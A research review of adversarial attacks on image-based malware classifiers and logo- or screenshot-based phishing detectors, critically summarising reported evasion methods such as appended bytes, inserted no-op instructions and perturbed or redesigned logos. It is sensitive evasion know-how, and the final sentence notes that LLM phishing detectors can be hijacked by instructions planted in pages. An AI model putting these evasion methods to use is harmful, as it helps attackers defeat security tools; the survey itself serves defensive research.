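Roy and Di Troia conclude that minimal changes drastically reduce accuracy, but the changed pixels may not have caused some of these drops. Malimg has 408 images of VB.AT and 97 of Wintrim.BX, so a network that always predicted VB.AT would be right about 81% of the time. The same network would score 50% on the salted test sets, which contain equal numbers from each class. This matches the results for LeNet and DenseNet on Malimg. Always predicting one class would also explain why their accuracy on the enlarged dataset was the same at every salting rate.

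The tests with harmless files have a similar flaw. The figures before salting cover only harmless images, so a network that labeled every image harmless would score 100%. It would then score 50% on the salted set, as DenseNet did on Malimg.

The networks whose accuracy on salted images started near 100% and fell as the salting rate rose are much better evidence. On the enlarged dataset, their accuracy fell towards zero as they increasingly mistook salted malware for harmless files and salted harmless files for malware. Less than 1% of the pixels had therefore outweighed all the others. A likely reason is that a single bright pixel in a black area produces a strong response in a convolutional filter, although Roy and Di Troia did not test this. AlexNet's accuracy of zero is harder to believe, because a network must separate the two classes perfectly to be wrong every time. A mix-up of labels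 is a more likely cause than five changed pixels.

### Packing

Packing changes the image's texture, layout and often its size. Compressed or encrypted bytes look like random noise, and a shorter file produces a smaller image, possibly with a different width.

Brosolo and colleagues packed their files with UPX, a common free packer, and tested the network that they had trained on the original collection. They also tried a program that replaces individual instructions with equivalent ones. The F1 score, given here as a percentage, hardly changed when instructions were replaced, but packing more than halved it:

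| Training files | Original test files | Instructions replaced | Packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.8% | 84.7% | 35.7% |
| Some packed or altered | 87.7% | 85.2% | 51.1% |

Precision, the share of the network's labels that were correct, fell from 93.4% to 39.5% on packed files. The paper summarises the loss as up to 50%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because UPX could pack only about a quarter of the files and none from four of the families. Some files were already packed, including every file in the Elkern family.

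The heat maps suggest why the two kinds of change had different effects. Replaced instructions are scattered thinly through the code and barely alter the texture, so the maps stayed much the same. After packing, the highlighted areas tended to move from the top of the picture to the bottom. UPX rewrites the header and sections but copies any overlay, the extra data after the last section, into the new file unchanged. The network had apparently shifted to relying on this unchanged data.

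Nataraj's classifier did well on packed malware, but it had the advantage of training on the same packers. Malware families also tend to use their own custom packers, according to *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning*, so their packed variants can still resemble one another. Classification becomes harder when a malware author switches to a packer the classifier has not seen with that family.

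Publishers of legitimate software also pack their programs, so a detector cannot treat packing alone as a sign of malware. In *ViPER*, Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) collected 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless Windows programs. An analysis tool identified 76.2% of the malicious files and 73.1% of the harmless ones as packed. The team trained a vision transformer to recognise both malware and packing, and used its packing result to adjust its malware score.

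The transformer recognised packing with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 96.9%, and malware with 85.2%. Without any information about packing, the same transformer scored 85.0% on malware, so the extra task added about a quarter of a percentage point. Another evaluation of the full design gave 85.9%, and Qaiser and colleagues attribute the difference between the two evaluations to random variation in training. The gain from the extra task is smaller than that difference, too small to count as an improvement. They also don't report separate malware scores for packed and unpacked files, which would show whether the design helps where it is meant to.

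### High accuracy on familiar files

The type of network that failed on packed files scored 98% when Brosolo and colleagues trained and tested it on Malimg. A classifier can score this high by relying on cues such as the order of sections, the look of the header or the texture left by a particular packer. A malware author can change all of these in a program without changing its harmful behavior.

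The cues may work less well on other collections, even without an attack. A ResNet18 that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on 17 families from the newer RawMal-TF dataset, with 1,000 files per family, reached only 72.8%. *Through the Static*, another paper by Brosolo and colleagues, cites a 2019 study in which Beppler and colleagues repeated earlier texture experiments on a broader, unfiltered set of malware and found that biased sample selection could have made the earlier results unrealistically good.

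Detectors that read raw bytes without converting them to an image can have the same weakness. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) examined two such detectors on 420 Windows programs and estimated how much each part of a file contributed to the result. For harmless programs, the unused gaps that compilers leave between sections accounted for 26% of the total contribution in one detector and 41% in the other. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and the method depends on gradients. The gaps contain no instructions, and the Windows file format allows a program's author to fill them with other bytes.

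## From a changed image back to a working program

A malware author who knows exactly which pixels to change still has to produce a file that does everything the original did and that the converter will turn into the attacked picture or something close to it. A converter follows a fixed procedure from file to picture, but Park and Yener (2020) explain in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that reversing it has no unique answer, and that a file that fits the picture may not contain the original program's logic. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

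### One grey level can change an instruction

On the x86 processors in most Windows computers, byte 116 can begin a short jump that the processor makes if two values are equal, and byte 117 begins the same jump for unequal values. Suppose a program compares a typed password with the right one and jumps to the protected part if they match. If an attack brightens the pixel for byte 116 to 117, the program rejects the right password and accepts every wrong one. The change is 1/255 of the brightness scale, smaller than any budget in the experiments described so far.

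*Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation* (Park, Khan and Yener, 2019) gives another example. The bytes 137 and 200 together make the processor copy a number from one register (a small store inside the processor) to another. Changing 200 to 201 makes the instruction copy a register to itself, which has no effect. The other register therefore keeps its old number, and the program may fail much later as a result.

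Many other bytes, such as the letters in an error message or the padding between sections, can change without stopping the program. But FGSM and PGD change most of the picture, regardless of which bytes are safe to change. Even if each changed byte had a 99% chance of being harmless, independently of the rest, the chance that 1,000 changes would all be harmless is about 1 in 23,000. Brosolo and colleagues raise this objection to ATMPA in their survey, saying that its attacked pictures no longer preserve the structure of the malware, so the attack does not work on real Windows programs.

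### What resizing adds

Under Nataraj's rule, a file of 1,048,576 bytes becomes an image 1,024 pixels wide and therefore 1,024 high. If the converter shrinks this image to 224×224, each remaining pixel represents about 21 bytes. These bytes come from a block between four and five pixels on each side, so in the file they form several short runs, each starting about 1,024 bytes after the previous one.

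If the converter averages each block of 21 bytes into one pixel, an attacker can brighten that pixel by one grey level by adding 21 to a single byte, by adding 1 to all 21 bytes, or in many other ways. There are 256²¹ possible sequences of 21 bytes and only 256 grey levels, so each grey level corresponds on average to 256²⁰ sequences, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Many different files therefore match the attacked picture, and almost all of them would be useless as programs.

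Averaging also gives the attacker some freedom, because changing one unused byte from 0 to 255 brightens its pixel by about 12 levels, nearly five times a budget of 0.01. A block with a single spare byte may be enough, but a block made entirely of code has none. With nearest-neighbour resizing, only one of the 21 bytes affects the pixel, so if that byte belongs to an instruction, changing the other 20 doesn't help.

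### COPYCAT: five attacks and no working programs

In *COPYCAT*, Khormali, Abusnaina and colleagues (2019) measured how far standard image attacks are from producing usable malware. Their Windows data consisted of the BIG 2015 malware and 1,000 harmless programs from Windows 10. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise the nine malware families and a benign class, reaching 99.12% accuracy, and then attacked it with full knowledge of its weights.

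Besides FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, they used DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the label changes, and the momentum iterative method, which resembles PGD but keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. FGSM, PGD and the momentum method had a budget of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels.

| Attack | Misclassified | Pixels changed | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.08% | 83.92% | 25.86 |
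| PGD | 99.63% | 89.14% | 23.11 |
| Momentum iterative method | 99.54% | 85.27% | 25.08 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.45% | 71.44% | 4.09 |
| DeepFool | 99.45% | 75.68% | 3.23 |

The last column gives the square root of the sum of squared changes. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool made much smaller changes than the others by this measure, but they still altered more than 71% of the pixels. Carlini-Wagner changed 7,316 pixels, typically by 12 grey levels each. Changes of that size may look faint in a picture, but for a program the number of changed bytes matters more than the size of each change, because even a small change to a byte can produce a different instruction.

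Khormali and colleagues report that none of the attacked files could run. This was also true of their second dataset, which contained 2,899 malicious programs for connected devices such as routers and cameras, and 207 harmless ones. On that dataset, FGSM fooled the network 93.19% of the time, and all the other attacks fooled it every time.

### Adding bytes to the end of the file

Khormali and colleagues then left the original bytes unchanged and added new ones where the program would never execute them, usually at the end. In the padding version, one of two they tried, they altered the file's image with one of the five methods and appended the altered image's bytes to the original file, roughly doubling its size. The highest misclassification rate was 79.9%, with the momentum method. The caption for this result describes the attacked files as benign, so the rate may reflect how often padding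 made harmless software look malicious, which would not help a malware author.

In the second version, sample injection, they appended an entire harmless program to the malware. This requires no gradients and no access to the model's internals. The results for Windows malware were:

| Size of the added program | Labelled benign | Given the wrong malware family | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 MB | 56.1% | 20.1% | 76.2% |
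| 1.4 MB | 37.8% | 52.4% | 90.2% |
| 3.5 MB | 63.0% | 26.3% | 89.3% |
| 4.4 MB | 73.5% | 25.4% | 98.9% |

The abstract reports that 98.9% of the malware was misclassified, but this includes about a quarter that was only assigned to another malware family. The relevant figure for evading a detector is the 73.5% classified as benign. Khormali and colleagues conclude that larger additions work better, but adding the 1.4 MB program made far less malware look benign than adding the 1.2 MB one, so the appearance of the added program evidently matters too.

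Adding a harmless program of 1.0 MB to the malware for connected devices succeeded 67.5% of the time, and adding one of 3.6 MB succeeded 95.5% of the time. Increasing the addition to 11.5 MB raised the rate by only one percentage point.

According to Khormali and colleagues, every file made by padding or injection could run. The Windows malware samples from BIG 2015 have no headers, so they could not run even before the attack. Unless Khormali and colleagues had the original files from elsewhere, they must have inferred this result for Windows malware from the method instead of testing it. The inference is reasonable, since bytes after the end of a program normally don't affect it, but a program that checks its own size or reads data from its own end could still fail.

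These additions can hardly be called small perturbations. If an attacker appends 4.4 MB to the file of 1,048,576 bytes, the original content shrinks to a little over 40 of the picture's 224 rows. The other rows, more than four-fifths of the picture, show a harmless program, so the label "benign" is correct for most of the classifier's input. Each pixel also now represents about 108 bytes instead of 21, so much of the malware's fine texture disappears.

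The per-pixel budget is a poor measure of such a change, because almost any pixel of the resized picture may differ by almost any amount even though no byte of the original program differs. File growth is a more useful measure, and by that measure the attack is enormous. The attack is also crude, because a defender may be able to remove the extra bytes before making the picture. The file grows quickly in the padding version as well. Khormali and colleagues estimate that forcing a ten-class classifier to give a chosen answer would make the file about ten times larger.

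### Adding instructions that do nothing

Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection*, wanted changes that a defender could not remove by cutting off the end of the file. They added instructions that do nothing, such as adding zero to a register or copying a register to itself, and placed them among the program's own instructions.

The method first creates gaps between existing instructions, never inside one. It then runs a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that can change only the pixels in those gaps, minimising

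‖*Mδ*‖₂ + *C* · *f*(*x* + *Mδ*)

Here *x* is the picture of the enlarged program, and *f* and *C* correspond to *f* and *c* in the original attack. The mask *M* is 1 for pixels in the gaps and 0 for all others, so multiplying by it cancels any change to the original instructions.

The result is a target picture that the detector mislabels, but its gaps contain arbitrary numbers. The method therefore fills each gap with the available sequence of do-nothing instructions whose byte values are closest to those in the target. Suppose the target values for a two-byte gap are (100, 200), and the attacker can choose between two sequences with the invented values (110, 190) and (60, 210). Their distances from the target are √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and √(40² + 10²), or about 41, so the method uses the first.

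This works like rounding, except that the nearest permitted value can be dozens of grey levels away, so the replacement may undo the attack. If the detector still recognises the malware, the search starts again from the new picture, for up to ten rounds.

Benkraouda and colleagues tested the method on 174 files from Dialplatform.B, a Malimg family with about 622 instructions per file. They gave each instruction a gap of eight bytes. The attack succeeded on 172 files (98.9%), took 77.8 seconds on average and made the files about 36% larger. In the two failures, the search kept returning to the same failed solutions. On 11 files from another family, each with at least 200,000 instructions, the attack succeeded nine times but took about six hours per file. It worked poorly on malware with very little code, which has few places for gaps.

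The detector was not a hard target. Benkraouda and colleagues trained it on a balanced dataset with only about 150 harmless programs, which came from a different collection than the malware. It correctly labelled 99% of the malware and all of the harmless programs, but with so few files, a network can do that by relying on superficial differences between the two collections.

Park and colleagues had already used do-nothing instructions in 2019. They generated an adversarial image with FGSM or the Carlini-Wagner method, then used an algorithm similar to string matching to choose the insertions that brought the file closest to that image. One pass reduced the accuracy of two small image networks from about 86% to about 45%, and repeated passes reduced it to zero. The networks classified malware by family, so an error did not necessarily mean that malware was mistaken for harmless software.

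### Checking that the program still works

Benkraouda and colleagues did not run their edited malware. They argue that the edits preserve its behaviour because they inserted only instructions that do nothing, and only between existing instructions. For future work, they propose an automatic check that each file runs.

Their argument covers what the new instructions do, but inserting them also moves everything that follows. A short jump stores the distance to its destination. If a jump should skip ten bytes and an attacker inserts eight more among them, it lands in the wrong place unless someone corrects the distance. Other addresses need similar corrections. This is hard to test with Malimg because it contains only images, and Park and colleagues note that its file headers are incomplete.

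*A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2021) describes two ways to keep an edited program working. An attacker can edit only places that should not affect the program's behaviour, or run each edited file in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and discard those that behave differently. Most of the results in this section rely on the first approach.

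Park and Yener's survey discusses a 2018 attack by Anderson and colleagues that used only edits meant to be safe, such as renaming sections and adding bytes to unused space. The edits still broke some Windows programs that used rare features of the file format or deliberately violated its rules, and malware authors have good reason to do both. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) also found that a tool described as safe may not be, since the paper's own file editor produced valid files more often than the editors in two earlier attack programs. The paper calls for a more reliable test of whether edited Windows files still function.

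A sandbox test is stronger evidence that the edited program still works, though some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox. If the edited file shows no harmful behaviour, an experimenter would have to check that the original was harmful in the same environment before concluding that the edit broke it. Without such tests, a reported success rate is best read as an upper limit on the share of files that would evade the detector and still work.

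### When an image classifier is harder to evade

Mekdad, Naseem and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Image-Based Malware Detection Against Adversarial Attacks*, viewed byte images more favourably. They compared an image-based convolutional network with MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a file as a sequence of bytes. In black-box tests, about 5% of the altered malware evaded the image classifier, while 44% to 54% evaded MalConv.

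The project's web page, Florida International University's *Robustness of Image-based Malware Detection against Adversarial Attacks*, describes a classifier that used 100×100-pixel images and an attacker who could add at most 10% to a file. In the black-box tests, the attacker appended random bytes or bytes from harmless programs. In the white-box tests, the attacker started with the same kinds of bytes and adjusted them with FGSM.

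| Added bytes | Image classifier evaded | MalConv evaded |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.66% | 54.66% |
| From harmless programs | 5.11% | 44.22% |
| Random, adjusted by FGSM | 100% | 55.18% |
| From harmless programs, adjusted by FGSM | 46.69% | 55.19% |

The image classifier loses its advantage when the attacker knows the model. With random starting bytes, the image classifier did much worse than MalConv. *Feasibility of Malware Visualization Techniques against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, an earlier poster on the project by Oz, Naseem and colleagues, had reported that the image classifier resisted all four kinds of attack and needed no further defence. The later results contradict this for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

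MalConv is also an unreliable benchmark. Hrdonka and Jureček (2026), in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, list earlier attacks on it with evasion rates from 8.4% to almost 100%. In their own tests on Linux malware, edits based mainly on random data evaded MalConv only 3.87% of the time, far below the 54.66% in the table. Each team trains its own copy, and the training data affect the results. The poster's experiments used BIG 2015, whose files have no headers, but Park and Yener cite work by Demetrio and colleagues showing that MalConv usually relies heavily on the header. A MalConv trained on BIG 2015 would have to rely on other parts of the file, so it may be easier or harder to evade than usual.

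### Access, budget and the position of the change

Four results that seem to conflict become easier to understand side by side:

| Attack on an image classifier | Knowledge of the model | Bytes added | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mekdad and colleagues, unadjusted bytes | None of its internals | Up to 10%, at the end | 5–6% |
| Mekdad and colleagues, bytes adjusted by FGSM | Full | Up to 10%, at the end | 47–100% |
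| Khormali and colleagues, harmless program | None of its internals | 4.4 MB, at the end | 73.5% labelled benign |
| Benkraouda and colleagues, do-nothing instructions | Full | About 36%, between instructions | 98.9% |

The two results from Mekdad and colleagues are the cleanest comparison because they share the same classifier and limit on added bytes. Knowing the model raised the success rate from about 5% to at least 47%. The attack by Khormali and colleagues shows that an attacker who doesn't know the model can compensate by adding more bytes, although their classifier was different and may have been easier to fool.

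Resizing probably explains part of the low black-box rate. If the file of 1,048,576 bytes grows by 10% and the converter shrinks it to 100×100 pixels, the new bytes fill about nine rows at the bottom, with about 115 bytes behind each pixel. If those bytes are random and the converter averages them, nearly every pixel in those rows ends up close to mid-grey, typically within about seven grey levels, so the band carries little information. An attacker who knows the gradient can avoid this by giving all the bytes behind a pixel similar values, and so control the nine rows almost completely. MalConv does not average neighbouring bytes before processing them.

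If the converter truncates long files instead of shrinking them, bytes appended to them don't appear in the image. Bytes inserted near the start would still shift everything after them and push some of the original content out of the image.

Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that position matters. A method that only appends bytes lowered the accuracy of three image classifiers by less than two percentage points, which fits the black-box result of Mekdad and colleagues. But inserting do-nothing instructions at random, without guidance from a model, lowered the accuracy of the two small image networks from about 86% to between 20% and 30%, and that of Inception v3 from 86% to between 40% and 50%. The image classifiers were easier to fool in this test than MalConv, whose accuracy fell only from 99% to between 80% and 90%.

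The geometry of the picture is a likely reason. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, two bytes 1,024 places apart in the file appear one above the other. If an attacker inserts eight bytes between them, they end up eight columns apart. Insertions scattered through the code therefore distort vertical patterns all over the picture, even where the original instructions are intact. MalConv reads the file as a one-dimensional sequence, so it doesn't use these vertical patterns. Appending bytes leaves the original rows aligned and only squeezes them together when the converter resizes the picture.

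### Recent attacks on Linux programs

Some newer work has moved from Windows programs to ELF files, the standard format for Linux programs. In 2025, Ravi, Chaturvedi and Shafique presented ADVeRL-ELF, which uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to add do-nothing instructions to a program's code. According to Hrdonka and Jureček, it attacked a ResNet18 that classified images of malware for connected devices with ARM processors, and succeeded on 59.5% of the files. That is well below the 98.9% of Benkraouda and colleagues, but the two attacks were tested on different networks, datasets and types of program, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

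Attacks that repair the file after inserting instructions also tend to have more modest reported results. El Maouaki and colleagues corrected the jumps and addresses, checked the structure of every rebuilt file and test-ran some harmless programs. At best, 32.9% of the rebuilt malware was classified as benign, compared with 52.3% for PGD on the pixels, though the two rates do not count the same set of files.

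Hrdonka and Jureček attacked MalConv, rather than an image classifier, using twelve kinds of edit to Linux malware. Some edits added or changed sections, some used the space between the parts of the program that the system loads into memory, and others replaced instructions or registers with equivalents. Their attack generated many edited versions of each file and kept those that MalConv scored as least malicious. It succeeded for 67.74% of the malware that MalConv had originally detected.

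Changing instructions and registers alone never succeeded. Editing only unused space and the end of the file worked 49.68% of the time. Text strings typical of harmless programs were by far the most effective additions, wherever they appeared in the file, while code from harmless programs did no better than random data. Hrdonka and Jureček attribute the results to MalConv's sensitivity to strings. They plan to test more thoroughly whether the edited programs run.

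Image classifiers can also tolerate equivalent instructions, as in the earlier experiment by Brosolo and colleagues. Park and colleagues tested the highest-scoring BIG 2015 competition model, which combined image features with other features. Randomly replacing instructions with equivalent ones lowered its accuracy from 98.6% to 97.4%, while rearranging the code and linking the pieces with extra jumps lowered it to 39.5%. MalGuise also changes the path the processor takes through the file, by rerouting the program's function calls through added code. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* describes it as having the highest success rate among existing attacks on malware detectors.

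## Perturbed logos and web page screenshots

Phishing pages are fake login pages, not malware, but they provide the best-tested case of image models that look for malicious content in screenshots.

The attacker has more freedom here than a malware author, because whoever builds a web page chooses what it looks like. An altered logo can go onto the page as an ordinary picture without breaking the login form. The main limit is that visitors must still mistake the page for the real one.

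### How a logo detector works

Most of the attack studies target Phishpedia, a detector from 2021, or its successor PhishIntention. *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors* (Roh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes how such systems work. The detector loads the page in a browser and takes a screenshot, and a neural network finds the logo in it. Another network, trained to give logos of the same brand similar vectors (lists of numbers), turns the logo into a vector. The detector compares this vector with those of well-known logos on a stored reference list. If one is similar enough, the detector checks whether the web address belongs to that brand, and reports phishing if it does not.

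PhishIntention also checks for a form where users enter a password. It represents a logo as a vector with two parts, one from a network that analyses the logo as a picture and one from a network trained to read text.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction.

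Suppose a stored logo has the vector (3, 4), and an accurate copy on a phishing page produces (4, 3). Real vectors have many more components, but the calculation is the same. The cosine similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me* (Hao, Diwan and colleagues, 2024) gives PhishIntention's threshold as 0.87, so the copy counts as a match and the detector checks the page's address. If the attacker alters the logo and its vector becomes (4, 1.5), the similarity falls to 18/(5 × 4.27), or 0.84. The detector no longer recognises the brand and lets the page through without checking its address.

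The altered logo does not have to resemble any other brand's logo. Most companies are not on the reference list, so a detector that treated every unknown logo as suspicious would raise far too many false alarms.

### Detection rates on real phishing pages

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven detectors on phishing pages that their crawler saved between July 2021 and July 2023. The collection contains 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. Of these, 312,355 imitate one of the 110 brands that the detectors had references for. To measure false alarms, the researchers used 2,500 archived snapshots of 100 genuine websites, one per site for each month.

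The table gives results for six detectors with an enlarged reference list. The "right brand" column is the share of flagged pages imitating known brands for which the detector named the correct brand.

| Detector | What it compares | Detected, known brands | Detected, all brands | Right brand | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | Logos | 66.2% | 52.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | Logos | 88.0% | 70.5% | 96.7% | 16.2% |
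| Involution | Logos | 84.8% | 66.7% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | Logos with screenshots | 86.4% | 86.3% | 33.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole screenshots | 40.6% | 41.3% | 66.0% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Whole screenshots | 31.3% | 30.3% | 22.9% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo flagged a larger share of genuine pages than of phishing pages, so its detection rate isn't evidence that it can tell them apart. EMD was not much better at doing so. The false alarm rates are rough because they are based on only 100 websites, and Phishpedia's 406 false alarms could have come from as few as 17 of them.

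The seventh detector, DynaPhish, extends PhishIntention by searching the web for logos not on its list. It raised no false alarms but caught only 22% of a sample of 4,190 phishing pages, partly because of a filter that looks for certain words in page titles.

Ji and colleagues then inspected 1,000 missed pages for each of the six detectors in the table. In 74% of Phishpedia's misses, the page visibly differed from the reference. The most common differences were an outdated logo (19.4% of misses) and a changed logo background (15.7%). Another 8.8% had no logo.

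In the remaining misses, the logo looked much like the reference. Ji and colleagues analysed 206 of these in which Phishpedia had found the right part of the page, and 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and their threshold of 0.83. They suggest that phishers may already be perturbing logos to score just below the threshold. This is weak evidence, because any logo that fails to match scores below the threshold, and ordinary differences between copies could produce the same scores.

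### Faint perturbations

Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, trained a neural network that takes a logo and generates a small change for each pixel. During training, a logo classifier with fixed weights scores the altered logos, and the generator learns to push the probability of every listed brand below 0.5, well below the threshold of about 0.8 that the classifiers used to accept a match. Once trained, the generator takes about 0.7 seconds per logo.

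They tested the attack on logos of 181 brands, against two vision transformers (ViT and Swin) and a network of the type used in Phishpedia. The detection thresholds allowed one false match per 1,000 logos from unlisted brands. Attackers who knew which classifier they faced could fool it more than 95% of the time. A generator trained on ViT also fooled the other classifiers at least 42% of the time. These rates include any logos that the classifier would have missed without a perturbation.

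Lee and colleagues also asked people to compare original and altered logos, allowing five seconds per pair. Among 30 students, 66% of the ratings for these pairs were 4 or 5 on a scale where 5 means similar, compared with 95% for identical pairs. The changes were sometimes visible, though a visitor to a phishing page would not have the original for comparison. A larger study with 287 online workers is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues conclude that the logos looked similar but report average ratings that were always below 3, which would mean the logos looked different on the scale they describe.

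These logos did much worse against PhishIntention, a complete detector. Hao and colleagues placed 2,057 of them on phishing pages, using only logos whose originals PhishIntention recognised, and 113 of the pages (5.5%) evaded it. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues had not trained their generators against PhishIntention, which also uses text recognition.

Attacks designed for the complete system are far more effective. Roh and colleagues had full knowledge of the networks in PhishIntention and DynaPhish and attacked several stages, including the network that finds the logo. Their attacks fooled the individual networks 84.1% to 95.6% of the time and reduced the share of phishing pages that the complete systems detected to between 3% and 33%. They allowed some visible perturbations because people rarely inspect the screenshots, so the results do not show that all these pages would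 convince a visitor.

The designers of Phishpedia and PhishIntention had reported attack success rates near zero with a defence called StepReLU. It rounds values inside the network up to the next multiple of a fixed number *α*:

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *α* · ⌈*x*/*α*⌉)

With *α* at 0.5, for example, 1.1 and 1.4 both become 1.5. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the output the same, so the calculated gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the input. But the network can still react strongly to slightly larger changes, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding. Researchers call this gradient masking. Roh and colleagues also found that the original test of PhishIntention used an incorrect implementation of one attack, which made the detector look more robust than it was.

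Lee and colleagues tried adversarial training instead. They replaced 30%, 50% or 70% of the ViT classifier's training logos with perturbed versions, which cut the original generator's success rate from above 80% to below 20%. But an attacker could adapt by training a new generator against the hardened classifier. These new generators succeeded about 90% of the time against the classifier trained on 30% perturbed logos, 80% against the one trained on 50%, and 60% against the one trained on 70%.

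### Visible changes to the logo

Faint perturbations are often less effective than crude edits. Ji and colleagues took pages from 110 genuine websites, altered the logos and paired the pages with imitation web addresses, so the right answer was always "phishing". The table gives the share that each detector caught:

| Logo on the page | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23.9% | 67.7% |
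| Removed | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| Colours changed | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Blurred | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| Font changed | 13.2% | 34.7% |
| Rotated | 22.8% | 65.9% |
| Perturbed with PGD | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Perturbed by a generator trained on ViT | 20.1% | 52.7% |

Both detectors missed many pages even with unaltered logos. PhishIntention ignores pages without a password form, and some of these were probably home pages. Both detectors also check only the main part of the address, so an address at "capitalone.aaa" can pass for one at "capitalone.com". The perturbations were computed on one model and reused on the others, so an attacker with full knowledge of a detector would do better than the last two rows suggest.

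A page with its logo removed is the hardest to detect, but it may also make visitors suspicious, which Ji and colleagues did not test. Hao and colleagues looked for a compromise with their LogoMorph attack, assuming that people overlook even large changes to a logo as long as it keeps its general style.

For the text in a logo, LogoMorph searches 2,556 fonts for one that looks similar to the original but brings the similarity score below the threshold. For the picture, it uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images step by step. Hao and colleagues retrained this model for each brand, minimising

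*L* = *L*ᵢₘₐ₉ₑ + *β* · max(0, *p* − *τ*)

Here *L*ᵢₘₐ₉ₑ is the diffusion model's usual training loss, and *p* is the similarity that PhishIntention's network computes between the new logo and the original. The target *τ* is 0.7. If *p* is 0.9, the penalty is 0.2 times *β*, and it disappears once *p* falls to 0.7, much as Carlini and Wagner's penalty disappears once the wrong class is far enough ahead. Training starts with a very small *β* so that the model learns the brand's style before moving away from the original logo.

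They tested the resulting logos on complete phishing pages for 18 brands. All 200 fonts they tried evaded PhishIntention for Bank of America, Outlook and Spotify, but only 37 did for PayPal. Success rates for altered pictures ranged from 44% for Outlook to 100% for Amazon and PayPal. Logos that combined altered pictures and text succeeded between 25% and 76% of the time.

An attacker needs only one logo that works, so even the low rates yield more than enough. Finding one is harder without access to the detector. When Hao and colleagues designed the logos using their own model, the share that evaded PhishIntention ranged from 2% for PayPal to 100% for Instagram.

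They also tested the pages on people. Each participant judged 18 screenshots, half of them phishing, without seeing the web addresses. The 100 participants who saw altered logos identified 59% of the phishing pages, while another 50 who saw ordinary phishing pages identified 45%, so the alterations made the pages somewhat easier for people to spot. The participants wrongly flagged only 21% of the genuine pages, whereas a coin toss would have flagged half, so Hao and colleagues are too harsh in describing the 59% as barely better than a coin toss. However, the participants knew they were looking for phishing, unlike most real visitors.

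Adversarial training did little against LogoMorph. After Hao and colleagues retrained PhishIntention on altered logos, 45% to 100% of each brand's test logos still evaded it. Adding the altered training logos to the reference list worked much better. It cut the evasion rate to 4% or less for 12 of the 18 brands, while false alarms rose only from 21 to 23 in 21,974 genuine pages.

The defence failed on the three brands whose logos contain no text, where the evasion rate was still 94% for AT&T, 81% for the Canadian bank CIBC and 68% for DHL. The defence worked best on logos that combine text and a picture, possibly because the test was easier for them. Hao and colleagues made these logos by pairing a limited set of fonts and pictures in thousands of ways and then divided a sample at random, so many test logos probably shared a font or picture with a logo on the list. They also did not redesign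 the attack against the larger list, whereas Lee and colleagues had redesigned theirs against their hardened classifiers.

### Attacks on whole screenshots

Detectors that compare whole screenshots depend less on the logo. In tests by Ji and colleagues, VisualPhishNet flagged 27% of pages with unaltered logos, 26% after visible changes and 29% after faint perturbations. For EMD, the figures were 50%, 49% and 48%. The pages with unaltered logos were genuine, so the first figure for each detector is its false alarm rate. Ji and colleagues call the results stable, but neither detector flagged the altered pages much more often than the genuine ones. Altering the logo is also a mild test of such detectors, because a logo covers only a small part of a screenshot.

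The LogoMorph pages evaded VisualPhishNet at rates from 0% for Netflix to 100% for AT&T, Instagram and LinkedIn. Hao and colleagues used only one phishing page per brand, so VisualPhishNet might also have missed the pages with 100% evasion if they had kept their original logos.

Attacking the whole screenshot is a more demanding test. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied the image classifier built into Google's Chrome browser. They collected 135 real phishing pages that it recognised and perturbed them with full knowledge of the model. All 135 then evaded it. The classifier shrank each screenshot to 48×48 pixels, so they had to find a full-size page that would shrink to the perturbed image. This resembles turning a perturbed byte image back into a program, but is much easier because a web page still works when its colours change. Two simple defences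 enabled the classifier to recognise most of the pages again.

### Newer pages, often without logos

The older logo detectors now miss most phishing pages, even unperturbed ones. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, tested these detectors on 19,131 pages from January to September 2024. PhishIntention detected 27.9% and Phishpedia 35.2%. A likely reason is that the original reference lists covered only 53 of the 253 brands in the collection. GPT-4.1, a vision-language model that received the screenshot, the address and the page's code, detected 93.9%. However, such models are vulnerable to instructions addressed to them in a phishing page, an attack that both *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) and *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) examine.

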